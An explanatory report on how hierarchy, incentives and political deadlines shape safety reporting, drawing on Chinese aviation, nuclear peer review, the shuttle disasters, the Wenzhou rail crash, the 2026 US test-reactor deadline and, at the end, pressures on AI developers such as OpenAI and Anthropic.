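A calculation shows why hiding an incident can look sensible. Suppose a technician makes a mistake that happens to hurt nobody. If she reports it, she will miss a promotion worth 6 months' pay to her. If she hides it and someone finds out, she will lose her job, which costs her 24 months' pay. She thinks the chance of discovery is 10%, so the expected cost of hiding the mistake is 10% of 24, or 2.4 months' pay. Hiding it is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is at least 25%, where both choices cost 6 months' pay.

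Immunity, anonymity and independent inspection can each change her decision:

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10% × 24 = 2.4 | Hide |
| Immunity saves her promotion and leaves only paperwork and embarrassment | 1 | 2.4 | Report |
| Her report is anonymous, with a 20% chance that her boss works out who wrote it | 20% × 6 = 1.2 | 2.4 | Report |
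| Independent inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 30% | 6 | 30% × 24 = 7.2 | Report |

Harsher punishment for hiding a mistake could also work in principle, but with a 10% chance of discovery, it would have to exceed 60 months of her pay. It could also backfire, because someone who panicked and hid a mistake on Monday would face the harsher punishment if they confessed on Tuesday, which would give them more reason to keep quiet.

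The numbers are invented, and real people also have consciences. Some will report a danger even if it gets them punished, as several doctors in Wuhan did. But a hospital or power station can't rely on having such a person on every shift.

### When superiors control careers

Now suppose the technician's boss wants the incident kept quiet. He can block her career for years, so reporting now costs her 18 months' pay. He can also delete the records, which cuts the chance of discovery to 5% and the expected cost of hiding the incident to 1.2 months' pay.

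Changes that were enough before may now fail. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 30%, the expected loss from hiding an incident is 7.2, still much less than the 18 from reporting it. Anonymity with a 20% chance of being identified lowers the expected loss from reporting to 3.6, still more than the 1.2 from hiding without inspectors. Reporting has the lower expected loss only with both changes, at 3.6 against 7.2. Immunity from the regulator may not help much, because a regulator can waive its own fines but can't make a boss promote someone.

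The ASRS works partly because a pilot's report goes to neither his employer nor the agency that licenses him. China's system could send a hospital's report to Beijing in hours, but local leaders still had power over the hospital. Anonymous reporting would have been hard to arrange, because health officials have to find the patients. A regulator also has to know which reactor lost power, and only a few people on a night shift could have reported it. In cases like these, protection has to come mainly from immunity that superiors can't undermine and from inspectors who can discover the problem themselves.

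China has since changed the incentives. A revised infectious disease law took effect in September 2025, and a new law on public health emergencies followed in November. Yang writes that the laws prohibit concealment and interference with reporting, and that lawmakers highlighted immunity for people who report. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. New surveillance rules also require officials to track fever clinic visits and online medicine sales. These rules may be the most useful change, because officials can notice a jump in fever cases without waiting for a doctor to risk reporting them.

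Yang expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak, but thinks the first uncertain days will remain the hardest test. Local officials still have careers to protect, and the Communist Party still leads disease control.

Since 2014, South Korea has paid rewards to people who report nuclear safety problems. It created a nuclear safety ombudsman after a scandal over forged test results for reactor parts in 2013, as Moon explains in *Attorney Lee Geum-ro Appointed as One of the 5 Nuclear Safety Ombudsmen*. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission's *Total of 26 million Won Will Be Given to Reporters* (2025) describes a case much like Kori 1. Managers at another reactor, Wolsong 4, had not told the regulator that mishandling of a circuit breaker had caused a loss of function. Someone reported them through an official channel, whereas the regulator learned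 about Kori 1 through gossip in a restaurant. The reward was 6.08 million won, or about $4,000, which would hardly make up for a lost career, though the legal maximum is 1 billion won.

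## State-run industries that adopted safety culture

Chinese airlines are the strongest evidence that state-run organisations can be safe, even though a state-owned company hid the blackout at Kori 1 and Wuhan's public hospitals bypassed the reporting system. The Chinese state owns the country's three biggest airlines, appoints their managers and oversees their regulator, yet Chinese airlines went from one of the world's worst safety records to one of its best in about a decade.

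People in the nuclear industry have had similar doubts about state control. *Human and Organizational Aspects of Assuring Nuclear Safety*, the proceedings of a 2016 IAEA conference, records participants asking whether safety culture, an idea developed largely in English-speaking countries, carries over to other political systems. The evidence is much better for aviation than for nuclear power.

### Why Chinese airlines kept crashing

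In the 1980s the Chinese government split its civil aviation monopoly into several state-owned airlines, according to CSIS's *How is Commercial Aviation Propelling China’s Economic Development?*. Passenger numbers then grew fast, by 30% in 1992 alone, and several aircraft crashed that year. The state newspaper China Daily blamed slack controls and said some airlines had "hurriedly expanded" and made their pilots fly overtime, the Los Angeles Times' *China’s Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported in 1993.

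In June 1994 a Tupolev airliner crashed minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people on board. The authorities first blamed an engine explosion. Six months later they charged five mechanics with wrongly reconnecting part of the autopilot system, according to *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (Pasztor, 2007). By then the government had dismissed its chief airline regulator. Days before the crash, his successor had approved the disclosure of scores of near-accidents in which pilots shut down engines in mid-flight, scraped wingtips on the ground or ran off the ends of runways.

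### How China reformed its airlines

Only a week after the Xi'an crash, Boeing began offering free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff, because it worried that more crashes would hurt its sales. Boeing and the FAA later helped China rewrite its aviation regulations. China had a strong reason to cooperate because the US could restrict Chinese airlines' flights to America. At crucial points, officials at China's regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), threatened to halt deliveries of new aircraft until the airlines took a long-term safety plan seriously.

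This was not enough at first. Fuller notes in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that crash rates stayed high through the late 1990s. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 hit a hillside near Busan, South Korea, killing 129 people. The captain had lost sight of the runway but kept descending, and his first officer, who had flown as a 767 co-pilot only twice before, warned him too late. A few weeks later 112 people died in a crash near Dalian, which officials eventually blamed on a passenger who had set the plane on fire.

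The government then put Yang Yuanyuan, a veteran airline pilot, in charge of the CAAC and made clear that there would be another shake-up if he failed. Yang temporarily banned Chinese airlines' domestic flights after midnight and restricted the creation of new airlines. The CAAC also required pilots to have more experience before they could carry passengers or become captains, although the country was short of pilots. Chinese managers and regulators spent three months at a time in the United States, part of it with airlines and aircraft manufacturers.

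Yang also let outsiders investigate failures. When a regional jet crashed at Baotou in November 2004, killing 54 people, foreign investigators reached the site within hours. China later allowed the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, to audit every Chinese airline and eventually release the findings.

Since the late 1990s, Chinese airlines have also had to monitor flight data. They download recordings from their planes and look for risky flying, such as approaches that are too fast or too steep. A manager can therefore find out about a bad landing even if neither pilot reports it.

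### How safe Chinese airlines became

Pasztor gives the figures up to 2007. Liu reported the CAAC's later total in the South China Morning Post. *China turned around its air safety record, but how safe is it?* cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, for the 2021 figures.

| Period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s to 2007 | Overall accident rate of Chinese airlines, calculated by Boeing | Fell roughly tenfold |
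| November 2004 to October 2007 | Hours flown without a jetliner crash | More than 8.5 million |
| August 2010 to February 2022 | Hours flown by passenger airlines without a major accident | 100 million |
| 2021 | Accidents per million departures | China 0, United States 0.69, world 0.57 |

Chinese airlines' run of 100 million flight hours without a major accident is very unlikely to be luck. If they had been averaging one major accident every 20 million hours, the chance of such a run would have been less than 1%. The CAAC reported the total itself, but even a secretive government would find it hard to hide an airliner crash, and ICAO's figures for 2008 to 2021 also put China's accident rate far below the global rate.

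### Punishment and secrecy

China punished people at both ends of the hierarchy, and the punishments probably had different effects. A regulator who will lose his job if a plane crashes can't conceal the crash, so he has to prevent it. But a mechanic may well be able to conceal a bad repair, and prosecuting five of his colleagues gives him a reason to. Flight-data monitoring reduces this problem for pilots, because they can't hide what the recorder captures. However, the data can't show what a pilot misunderstood or why he was tired, and pilots who expect punishment are less likely to explain.

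China has been much less open about its worst recent crash than it was about Baotou. In March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737 dived from 29,000 feet, killing all 132 people on board. In its last public update, in 2024, the CAAC said it had found no problems with the aircraft, the crew or the weather, according to Ynetnews' *Chinese cover-up exposed*. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* describes how in 2025 the CAAC refused a request for information about the investigation. The CAAC said disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", as quoted in Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*.

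The flight data became public through the United States. Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* reports that an anonymous Chinese citizen filed a freedom of information request with the NTSB in January 2026, and that in April the agency released a 33-page report on the plane's recorders. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the data showed someone deliberately cut the fuel supply to the engines in mid-flight. There may also have been a struggle in the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026). The evidence points strongly to a deliberate act, but no authority has confirmed the cause or named anyone responsible.

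If someone crashed the plane on purpose, the disaster is weak evidence about China's maintenance or its ordinary flight training. The secrecy is still harmful, because airlines everywhere would benefit from knowing whether there were warning signs and whether anyone on the crew's side noticed them.

### How Soviet operators joined international peer review

Soviet reactor operators had been unable to learn about accidents at other plants in their own country or abroad. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which was meant to change that, held its first meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Nearly all of the world's roughly 150 nuclear operators attended. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* quotes Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's electricity generating board, as saying it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

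One of WANO's first aims was for staff from every Soviet nuclear plant to visit Western plants, and for Western staff to visit every Soviet plant. It achieved this within two years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, and many plants formed lasting partnerships. WANO says it held its first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. By the end of 2009, every commercial nuclear plant in the world had hosted at least one.

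In a peer review by the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), people who run other nuclear plants visit for a couple of weeks, watch the staff at work, study their documents and give the operator a report. If the operator ignores it, WANO can send more visitors and eventually confront the company's board. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American body on which WANO was modelled, can put more pressure on operators. It gives each plant a rating that affects its insurance premiums, and it takes unresolved problems to the chief executives of all the US nuclear companies. After the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews and to sanctions. Until then, its reviews had covered how staff ran a plant but not its design or location, so they were badly suited to finding that a plant stood too low above the sea.

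WANO keeps its findings confidential, which helps reviewers and hosts to be frank, much as NASA's promise of confidentiality helps pilots to report mistakes. NASA publishes lessons from those reports with the names removed, but the public usually learns about a WANO review only from the plant's owner.

### What outsiders know about Russian nuclear safety

In July 2026 a team of 13 from WANO's Moscow centre reviewed Russia's floating nuclear plant, the Akademik Lomonosov. The state nuclear corporation Rosatom said the team found fewer areas for improvement than reviewers had in 2022, and the plant's director ranked it among Russia's best, according to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026). Only Rosatom's account is public. Rosatom also said that only Russian and Chinese experts took part in an earlier follow-up visit.

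The best independent evidence comes from the IAEA. In November 2018 its team, with experts from Canada, France, Germany, Japan and other countries, spent more than two weeks reviewing Rosenergoatom, the Rosatom subsidiary that runs Russia's nuclear power plants. The IAEA's *Corporate OSART mission to Rosenergoatom* describes managers as committed to improving safety. However, it says leaders' efforts to challenge current performance were "not always fully effective", and the company did not always learn enough from events to prevent them from recurring. Both problems are among the biggest worries in a strict hierarchy.

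A team of three returned for five days in October 2021. The IAEA reported that Rosenergoatom's internal overseers had begun to assess leadership and safety culture, and that the company had become better at reporting minor events. The company still needed to improve its prevention of severe injuries and deaths among staff, and its plans for severe accidents. The Russian government requested both reviews, and the agency does not treat them as inspections or full assessments of plant safety.

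Russia's war against Ukraine has since cut some of these ties. Ukraine's nuclear operator moved from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre in March 2022 (Interfax-Ukraine, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The Nuclear Energy Agency, a group of mostly rich countries, suspended Russia (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*). Russia has not left WANO. WANO's members had elected Rosenergoatom's chief inspector as president in 2019, before the invasion (Neftegaz.RU, *The Chief Inspector of Rosenergoatom Nikolay Sorokin becomes the new President*).

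A dispute in Egypt shows that outsiders can settle little from official statements. In June 2026 Egypt's nuclear plant authority wrote privately to Rosatom, which is building four reactors at El Dabaa. *'Deliberate negligence'* (Makuch, 2026) reports that the letter listed serious defects in the concrete and accused Rosatom of using "fictitious work" to exaggerate its progress. Rosatom replied that its procedures had confirmed none of the allegations. It also cited the sustained attention of Russian and Egyptian leaders as support for its safety culture. That is a poor argument, because attention from national leaders may make it harder for engineers to report defects. After Makuch's article appeared, the Egyptian authority said publicly that the project met the highest international standards.

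### China's nuclear safety programme

In 2014 China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration, and other agencies issued a policy statement on nuclear safety culture. They asked leaders to commit to safety, staff at every level to take responsibility for it, and organisations to set up ways to question, report and learn from safety problems. On paper this covers the three norms in INSAG's idea of safety culture that matter most to a subordinate. A 2019 government white paper, reprinted in China Daily's *Nuclear Safety in China*, mentions special campaigns and an assessment system to follow up the policy. It lists the core values as awareness of the rule of law, vigilance, self-discipline and cooperation, which concern discipline more than dissent. Article 9 of the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* makes strengthening nuclear safety culture a duty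 of the state.

Outside assessments of the results differ. Lam, Cheung and colleagues, in *China’s Response to Nuclear Safety Pre- and Post-Fukushima*, found that China's nuclear plants had modern reactor designs and a good operating record, with no event above level 1 on the seven-level international scale. But they judged safety culture to be weak, writing that some plant staff did not understand why precautions mattered and that Chinese employees tended to raise problems indirectly to avoid blame. The study relied on documents and newspaper articles and included no interviews with anyone at the plants.

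Lam and colleagues also thought the regulator was understaffed. It had about 1,100 staff for 60 reactors, including those under construction. That is 18 per reactor, compared with an American benchmark of 40. But by their own figures, the US regulator had only 30 per operating reactor.

The IAEA was more positive in July 2025, when a team of 24 reviewed China's nuclear regulator at the government's invitation. The team's leader, Mark Foy, a former head of Britain's nuclear regulator, praised China for building a capable, independent regulator and promoting a "healthy nuclear safety culture". Nuclear Engineering International reported that the members came from countries including the United States, Britain, France and Russia, so the team was unlikely to be biased in China's favour. They were reviewing the regulator, however, and one cannot tell from an inspector's competence whether a reactor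 operator would contradict his shift supervisor. There seem to be only official accounts on that question.

We can't answer the question from China's clean nuclear record either. The world's civil reactors had had three famous accidents by 2011. At the same rate per reactor, China's 59 reactors would have one about every 80 years, so a few decades without one would not show that they were safer than average.

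A state body can assess its own safety culture critically. Pakistan's nuclear regulator did so through interviews, surveys, observation and group discussions, and told the IAEA's 2016 conference that one of its weaknesses was "fear of reporting". China and Russia could publish similar findings without revealing anything about their reactor designs.

### Why aviation did better

Airlines fly so often that a regulator can see within a few years whether crashes are becoming rarer. China's political leaders could therefore hold Yang accountable for the trend, and the foreign auditors could check much of what produced it. Yang also had the power to slow the industry down. CKGSB, a Chinese business school, cites the aviation researcher Zheng Lei's view that safety standards may be too strict, because they limit how many flights airports can handle.

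China's nuclear industry has had some of this freedom too. After Fukushima, the government stopped approving new plants and spent nine months checking those it had. But serious nuclear accidents may be decades apart, which makes it far harder to hold officials accountable for results. State ownership by itself predicts little about safety, since the same government ran the railway where two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011.

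### Did equipment and rules do the work?

Culture may have had little to do with China's success in aviation safety. Liu credits heavy investment, strict protocols and new planes. Fuller argues that the improvement came from copying good rules and giving one accountable official the power to enforce them, not from Confucian respect for authority.

New planes and written rules were probably not enough on their own. The Air China crew at Busan was flying a Boeing, years after Boeing had begun helping to rewrite the regulations, and still failed to prepare properly for the approach. The lasting improvement came after the government gave Yang authority and he used it to restrain growth. The timing is only suggestive evidence that this caused the improvement, because the benefits of earlier training and newer planes were also building up.

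INSAG's concept of safety culture includes how governments and managers rank safety against output, so it also covers restraining growth for the sake of safety. Fuller's explanation is therefore compatible with a broad version of the concept. It more strongly challenges the narrower claim that flying became safer because junior staff questioned and corrected their superiors. There is little evidence that Chinese first officers became much more willing to challenge their captains.

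Strict rules can sometimes restrain a superior without a subordinate having to speak up. In 2007 Yang took the head of the FAA on a demonstration flight to a mountain airport at 11,000 feet. A gust rocked the plane on its final approach, and the pilots broke off the landing and circled to try again. Yang, who often flew China's president, looked anxious to take the controls. He was the most powerful man on board, but he left the pilots alone without being told to, because his own agency allowed only a few specially trained pilots to land there.

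This works best for dangers somebody has already thought of. At the IAEA's conference, the safety consultant Jean Pariès argued that tighter control makes people better at handling normal situations but less able to adapt to abnormal ones. Airline pilots fly much the same approaches millions of times a year, so regulators have had plenty of chances to write a rule for each common danger. People who run a new technology have far fewer such rules and depend more on someone noticing a problem and telling the boss.

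## Deadlines set by political leaders

Yang Yuanyuan could make Chinese flying safer partly because he could slow it down. A political leader who fixes a completion date takes that option away from the people running a project. They can then run out of time for the work that would have revealed a risk, and so take the risk without anyone ordering them to.

A fixed deadline usually cuts testing most because testing comes last. Suppose engineers plan nine months to build a machine and three months to test it, but building it takes eleven. If the deadline doesn't move, they have one month left for tests, a third of what they planned.

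A fixed date can also shift the burden of proof. Engineers normally have to show that a machine is safe before anyone uses it. Close to a deadline, managers tend to assume that the work will go ahead, so anyone who wants to stop it has to show that the machine is dangerous. That is much harder, especially if managers have postponed the test that could have revealed the danger.

### Normalisation of deviance

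Normalisation of deviance is when people gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard because earlier ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint completely, but engineers had been finding damaged rings after some flights since 1981. Each time, they studied the damage and decided that enough safety margin remained to fly again. They then judged the next flight's damage against what they had already accepted. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled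 the engineers.

Vaughan did not think the managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. They had mostly followed their procedures, which made the drift hard for them to notice.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of disaster on each flight from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance that twenty flights all go well is still 82%, compared with 98% without the shortcut. After twenty good flights, a manager has only slightly more reason than before to think the shortcut is harmless.

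### A reactor for the 1983 plan

Soviet planners counted output by the calendar year, so the end of December was an important deadline for anyone building a power station. Chernobyl's Unit 4 joined the grid in December 1983, before its turbine test was complete. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, argued in *The Legacy of Chernobyl* (1990) that the plant's director signed off the unit at the end of the year because thousands of people would otherwise have lost their bonuses. Medvedev was inferring the director's motives, but his account fits what the Soviet commission later found about bonuses in the industry.

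The unit also went into service despite the control-rod effect that physicists had just measured.

Turbine trials in 1984 and 1985 also failed. Meanwhile the reactor ran for more than two years without this backup for its cooling pumps and came to no harm, so fixing the problem did not seem very urgent.

The delay made the test more dangerous. A new RBMK core contains extra absorbers to balance its fresh fuel, and operators remove them as the fuel burns up. Hardly any absorbers remained in Unit 4 by April 1986, so boiling raised the reactor's power more than it would have in a fresh core. The fuel had also built up far more radioactive material. A test in 1983 might have failed too, but would have been much less likely to cause a disaster on that scale.

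The year-end date did not cause the reactor's faults. The operators in 1986 faced no political deadline, but they knew that if they abandoned the test that night, they would probably have to wait for the next maintenance shutdown to try again.

### Columbia and the date of 19 February 2004

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Sixteen days later the damaged wing failed as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

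The International Space Station had gone billions of dollars over budget, and the White House had in effect put NASA on probation. NASA committed itself to a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching Node 2, the module that would complete the American core of the station. To meet it, NASA had to fly ten shuttle missions in less than 16 months. Columbia's science mission did not visit the station, but any problem found during it could ground the shuttles that did.

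According to a statement published by SpaceRef, a space news site, a screen saver sent round NASA counted down the months, days and seconds to the launch of Node 2, which was still more than a year away. The statement argues that when leaders preach safety but constantly stress the schedule, workers soon learn that the schedule is what matters.

The shuttle's designers had specified that nothing should hit it during launch. But foam damaged it so often that managers came to see the damage as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same part of the tank and hit one of the boosters. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the goal of finishing Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying. The managers asked for a study of the foam, then launched two more missions, including Columbia's last, before the study was due.

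After engineers saw film of the January strike, they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Spaceflight Now reports that the board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped the effort after she could not find anyone with a formal requirement for the pictures. Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer, drafted an email that called the decision wrong and reminded his colleagues of NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

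The board noted that Rocha and his colleagues had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. The engineers could not get the pictures they needed as evidence without first making their case.

The board blamed both the need to keep to the schedule and the managers' belief that foam could not hurt the shuttle. According to SpaceRef's transcript of the board's press conference, a speaker called the effect of schedule pressure "impossible to quantify", but pointed to managers' concern about how the strike might affect the next mission. The belief about foam might have doomed Columbia even without a deadline. However, the deadline gave managers a reason not to re-examine that belief after the strike in October, when they still had time to ground the shuttles.

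Vaughan, who wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents, also blamed what she calls structural secrecy, in which information gets lost between the layers of an organisation. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) records her warning that the agency was still under economic strain and schedule pressure.

### High-speed rail and the Wenzhou collision

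China's railway minister, Liu Zhijun, pushed for "leapfrog" development, though his ministry had no single overriding deadline like NASA's. The country built thousands of kilometres of high-speed line within a few years, and the government sped up construction further after the 2008 financial crisis to stimulate the economy.

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The government's inquiry, published that December, found that lightning had blown a fuse in a signalling unit, which then kept transmitting old information that the track was clear. Railway engineers normally design signals to turn red if they fail, but this one stayed green. The inquiry blamed a state-owned signalling company for the flawed design and the ministry for approving the unit without proper field trials. It also found that railway staff had responded badly to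 the failure that night. The government announced punishments for 54 people, including Liu, whom it had already removed over corruption.

The inquiry criticised the ministry for putting construction speed ahead of safety. Engineers can design a bad signal even when they have plenty of time, so the hurry better explains why the signal was approved than why it was badly designed. A field trial that simulated a blown fuse might well have exposed the fault.

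The government then suspended approvals for new railway projects, ordered safety checks and lowered the trains' top speeds. Over the next decade the high-speed network grew several times larger without another collision on that scale. A country can therefore build quickly under state targets and have a good safety record, at least when the state is willing to stop and check its work.

### Three American reactors by the Fourth of July

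On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The date was the 250th anniversary of American independence and had no engineering significance. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), gave the department just over 13 months. Research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction, according to Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office.

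The department could move quickly because it regulates its own test reactors, whereas commercial ones normally need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It could also rewrite most of its safety rules without asking the public. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, revealed that it had done so and had given the new rules only to the companies. Officials had cut more than 750 pages, about two thirds of the total. Brumfiel, a journalist at the US public broadcaster NPR, described these changes among others:

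| Subject | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses | Keep them as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Requirement removed |
| Critical safety systems | One designated engineer responsible for understanding each system | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protection of water supplies | Use the best available technology | Requirement removed |
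| Security | Seven directives totalling over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |

The new rules also raised the dose a worker can receive before the department must open an accident investigation, and reduced record-keeping. Officials will therefore have fewer chances to learn from small failures.

The length of a rulebook is a poor measure of safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised shuttle managers and engineers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of the fundamentals of safety. Even Huff, who objected to the secrecy, thinks the rule on radiation doses deserves another look because people have often applied it too strictly. The department's decision to stop requiring designated engineers is harder to defend, though companies can still appoint them. The warning about Chernobyl's control rods lapsed partly because no one had that kind of duty.

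The department defended the changes as a way to speed up reviews while keeping safety and security standards. It published the rules in February 2026, a month after Brumfiel's report (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). NPR (2026) reported that it had also exempted the reactors from an environmental law that typically required a public assessment of the possible consequences of an accident. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026) that the new standards were vague, hard to enforce and left too much to the companies.

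Pressure could also reach the reviewers. Trump's order gives each approved applicant a team to help speed up its application. The team includes representatives of any office that can oppose or approve the application, and every member reports directly to the energy secretary, who is responsible for meeting the deadline. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, told companies that its job was to make sure "the government is no longer a barrier". Brumfiel points out that senior officials could use this arrangement to hurry safety reviews, but gives no example of this happening.

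The U.S. Department of Energy met its goal. Reactors built by Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy went critical in June 2026, and one built by Aalo Atomics followed on 4 July, according to *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The department's account mentions no accidents. In an earlier statement (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department had achieved the milestone "on a timeline many thought was unachievable".

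The modest target helped. Three of the four reactors ran only at zero power, sustaining a chain reaction but producing almost no heat. Such a test builds up very little radioactive material, so an accident would mainly endanger people close to the reactor. The U.S. Department of Energy had also originally aimed to have three reactors running outside the national laboratories, but only Valar's was. The other three were at Idaho National Laboratory.

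An agency that has publicly committed to a target often lowers its standards instead of admitting failure, according to a critique of NASA's response to the Columbia accident that SpaceRef published. The reactor programme relaxed its original target, but this probably made the work safer. Running a small experiment at an experienced laboratory is a much better way to meet a deadline than starting up a power plant before finishing its tests.

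The programme could also meet its goal even if some companies were late. The department had chosen 11 projects, and later added others such as Deployable's, but needed only three of them to succeed. Days before the deadline, NPR's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported that Radiant, another of the companies, would probably miss it. Its chief nuclear officer could say so openly because the president's goal did not depend on Radiant.

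Supporters and critics disagree about how much the success matters. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, told NPR that building small reactors was much better than talking about them for another 40 years. Lyman called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and warned against confusing these tests with a reactor that can generate electricity safely. *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) reports that experts think small reactors could still be years from supplying much power.

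Four successful start-ups are too few to settle whether the new rules are safe.

This matters more now that companies can use the test results to seek commercial licences. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided in October 2026 to let applicants rely on data from the government's test programmes. Applicants must still meet the commission's own requirements and identify any differences from the test reactor that could affect safety. If reviewers enforce these conditions strictly, the tests will give them useful evidence. But if they come to treat a few weeks without incident at low power as proof that the missing rules were unnecessary, the exceptions made for the anniversary could become the standard for much larger reactors.

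### Dates that can move

A project can miss even a deadline that nobody can move, if its leaders are willing to pay for the delay. Spacecraft can leave for Mars efficiently only about every 26 months, when the planets line up. In December 2015, NASA engineers could not stop a leak in the main instrument of InSight, a Mars lander due to launch the following March. The agency waited for the next opportunity, in 2018, at an extra cost of about $150 million, and the lander worked.

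The dates for Node 2 and the American reactors were different, because people had chosen them and could have chosen others. AI companies often worry about a rival's launch date, which is somewhere in between, because a company can't change it but can decide how much it matters.

Leaders who treat a movable deadline as fixed may overlook one that can't be moved. The launch of Node 2 could have been delayed by a few months, but Columbia's crew had only enough supplies to stay in orbit until about 15 February 2003. NASA later worked out that if it had discovered the damage early in the flight, it might have had time to send another shuttle to rescue them.

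US government staff held out against a political deadline in 2020. Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, wanted companies to follow at least half of the people in their trials for two months after the last dose, because serious side effects usually appear within that time. The White House held up the guidance that set out this requirement. On 6 October the FDA published the requirement anyway, in papers for its outside advisers, and the White House then gave way. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November and received it on 11 December.

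The FDA's scientists had several advantages that Rocha lacked. The law gave the decision to their agency, so the companies had to apply to it. The scientists had set a specific requirement before anyone knew the trial results, and could give a medical reason for it. Peter Marks, the official in charge of vaccines, had said publicly that he would resign if the government approved one before it was ready. The manufacturers also had reputations to protect, and nine of them had pledged in September not to seek approval early. Waiting risked lives, because Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day by late November. But if the FDA had approved a vaccine to meet an election deadline, many people might have been afraid to take it.

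Leaders who want speed can also set a time limit that starts when the safety work is ready. Trump's order on reactors also includes one of these, calling for test reactors at the department's own sites to be operating safely within two years of a "substantially complete application". If an applicant takes another three months to finish the safety analysis, the deadline falls three months later.

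## Who sets the pace at AI developers and who can stop the work

There is little public evidence that the race to build more capable AI is repeating Node 2, with politicians fixing the date and engineers cutting tests to meet it. Governments have set many dates for AI, mostly for their own agencies, and none of the dates in the table below required a company to finish a model. The best-documented decisions of 2026 come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the pressure on these two companies comes from each other and from investors.

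| Source of pressure | Date | Who had to meet it | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence department's AI strategy | 30 days after a model's public release | The department and its suppliers | Have the newest models ready for military use |
| US defence department's ultimatum | 27 February 2026 | Anthropic | Accept all lawful military uses of its models |
| Genesis Mission order | 21 August 2026 | US energy department | Try to demonstrate an AI platform for science |
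| China's "AI Plus" plan | 2027 and 2030 | Chinese officials and industries | Spread AI devices and agents through the economy |
| SoftBank's investment in OpenAI | 31 December 2025 | OpenAI | Restructure, or SoftBank could cut $40 billion to $20 billion |
| Rivals' releases | None fixed | Every developer | Keep customers and staff from leaving |

### What governments have demanded

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy for military AI that put speed first. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend. The strategy sets a 30-day deadline that starts when a company releases a model, so a company can delay a release for more tests without missing the deadline. The rule mainly limits the department's own testers, who have at most a month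 to learn how a new model behaves in military work.

Hegseth also told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Hegseth gave it until 17:01 on 27 February to accept them. When the company still refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on*, and nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their employers to resist the same demand.

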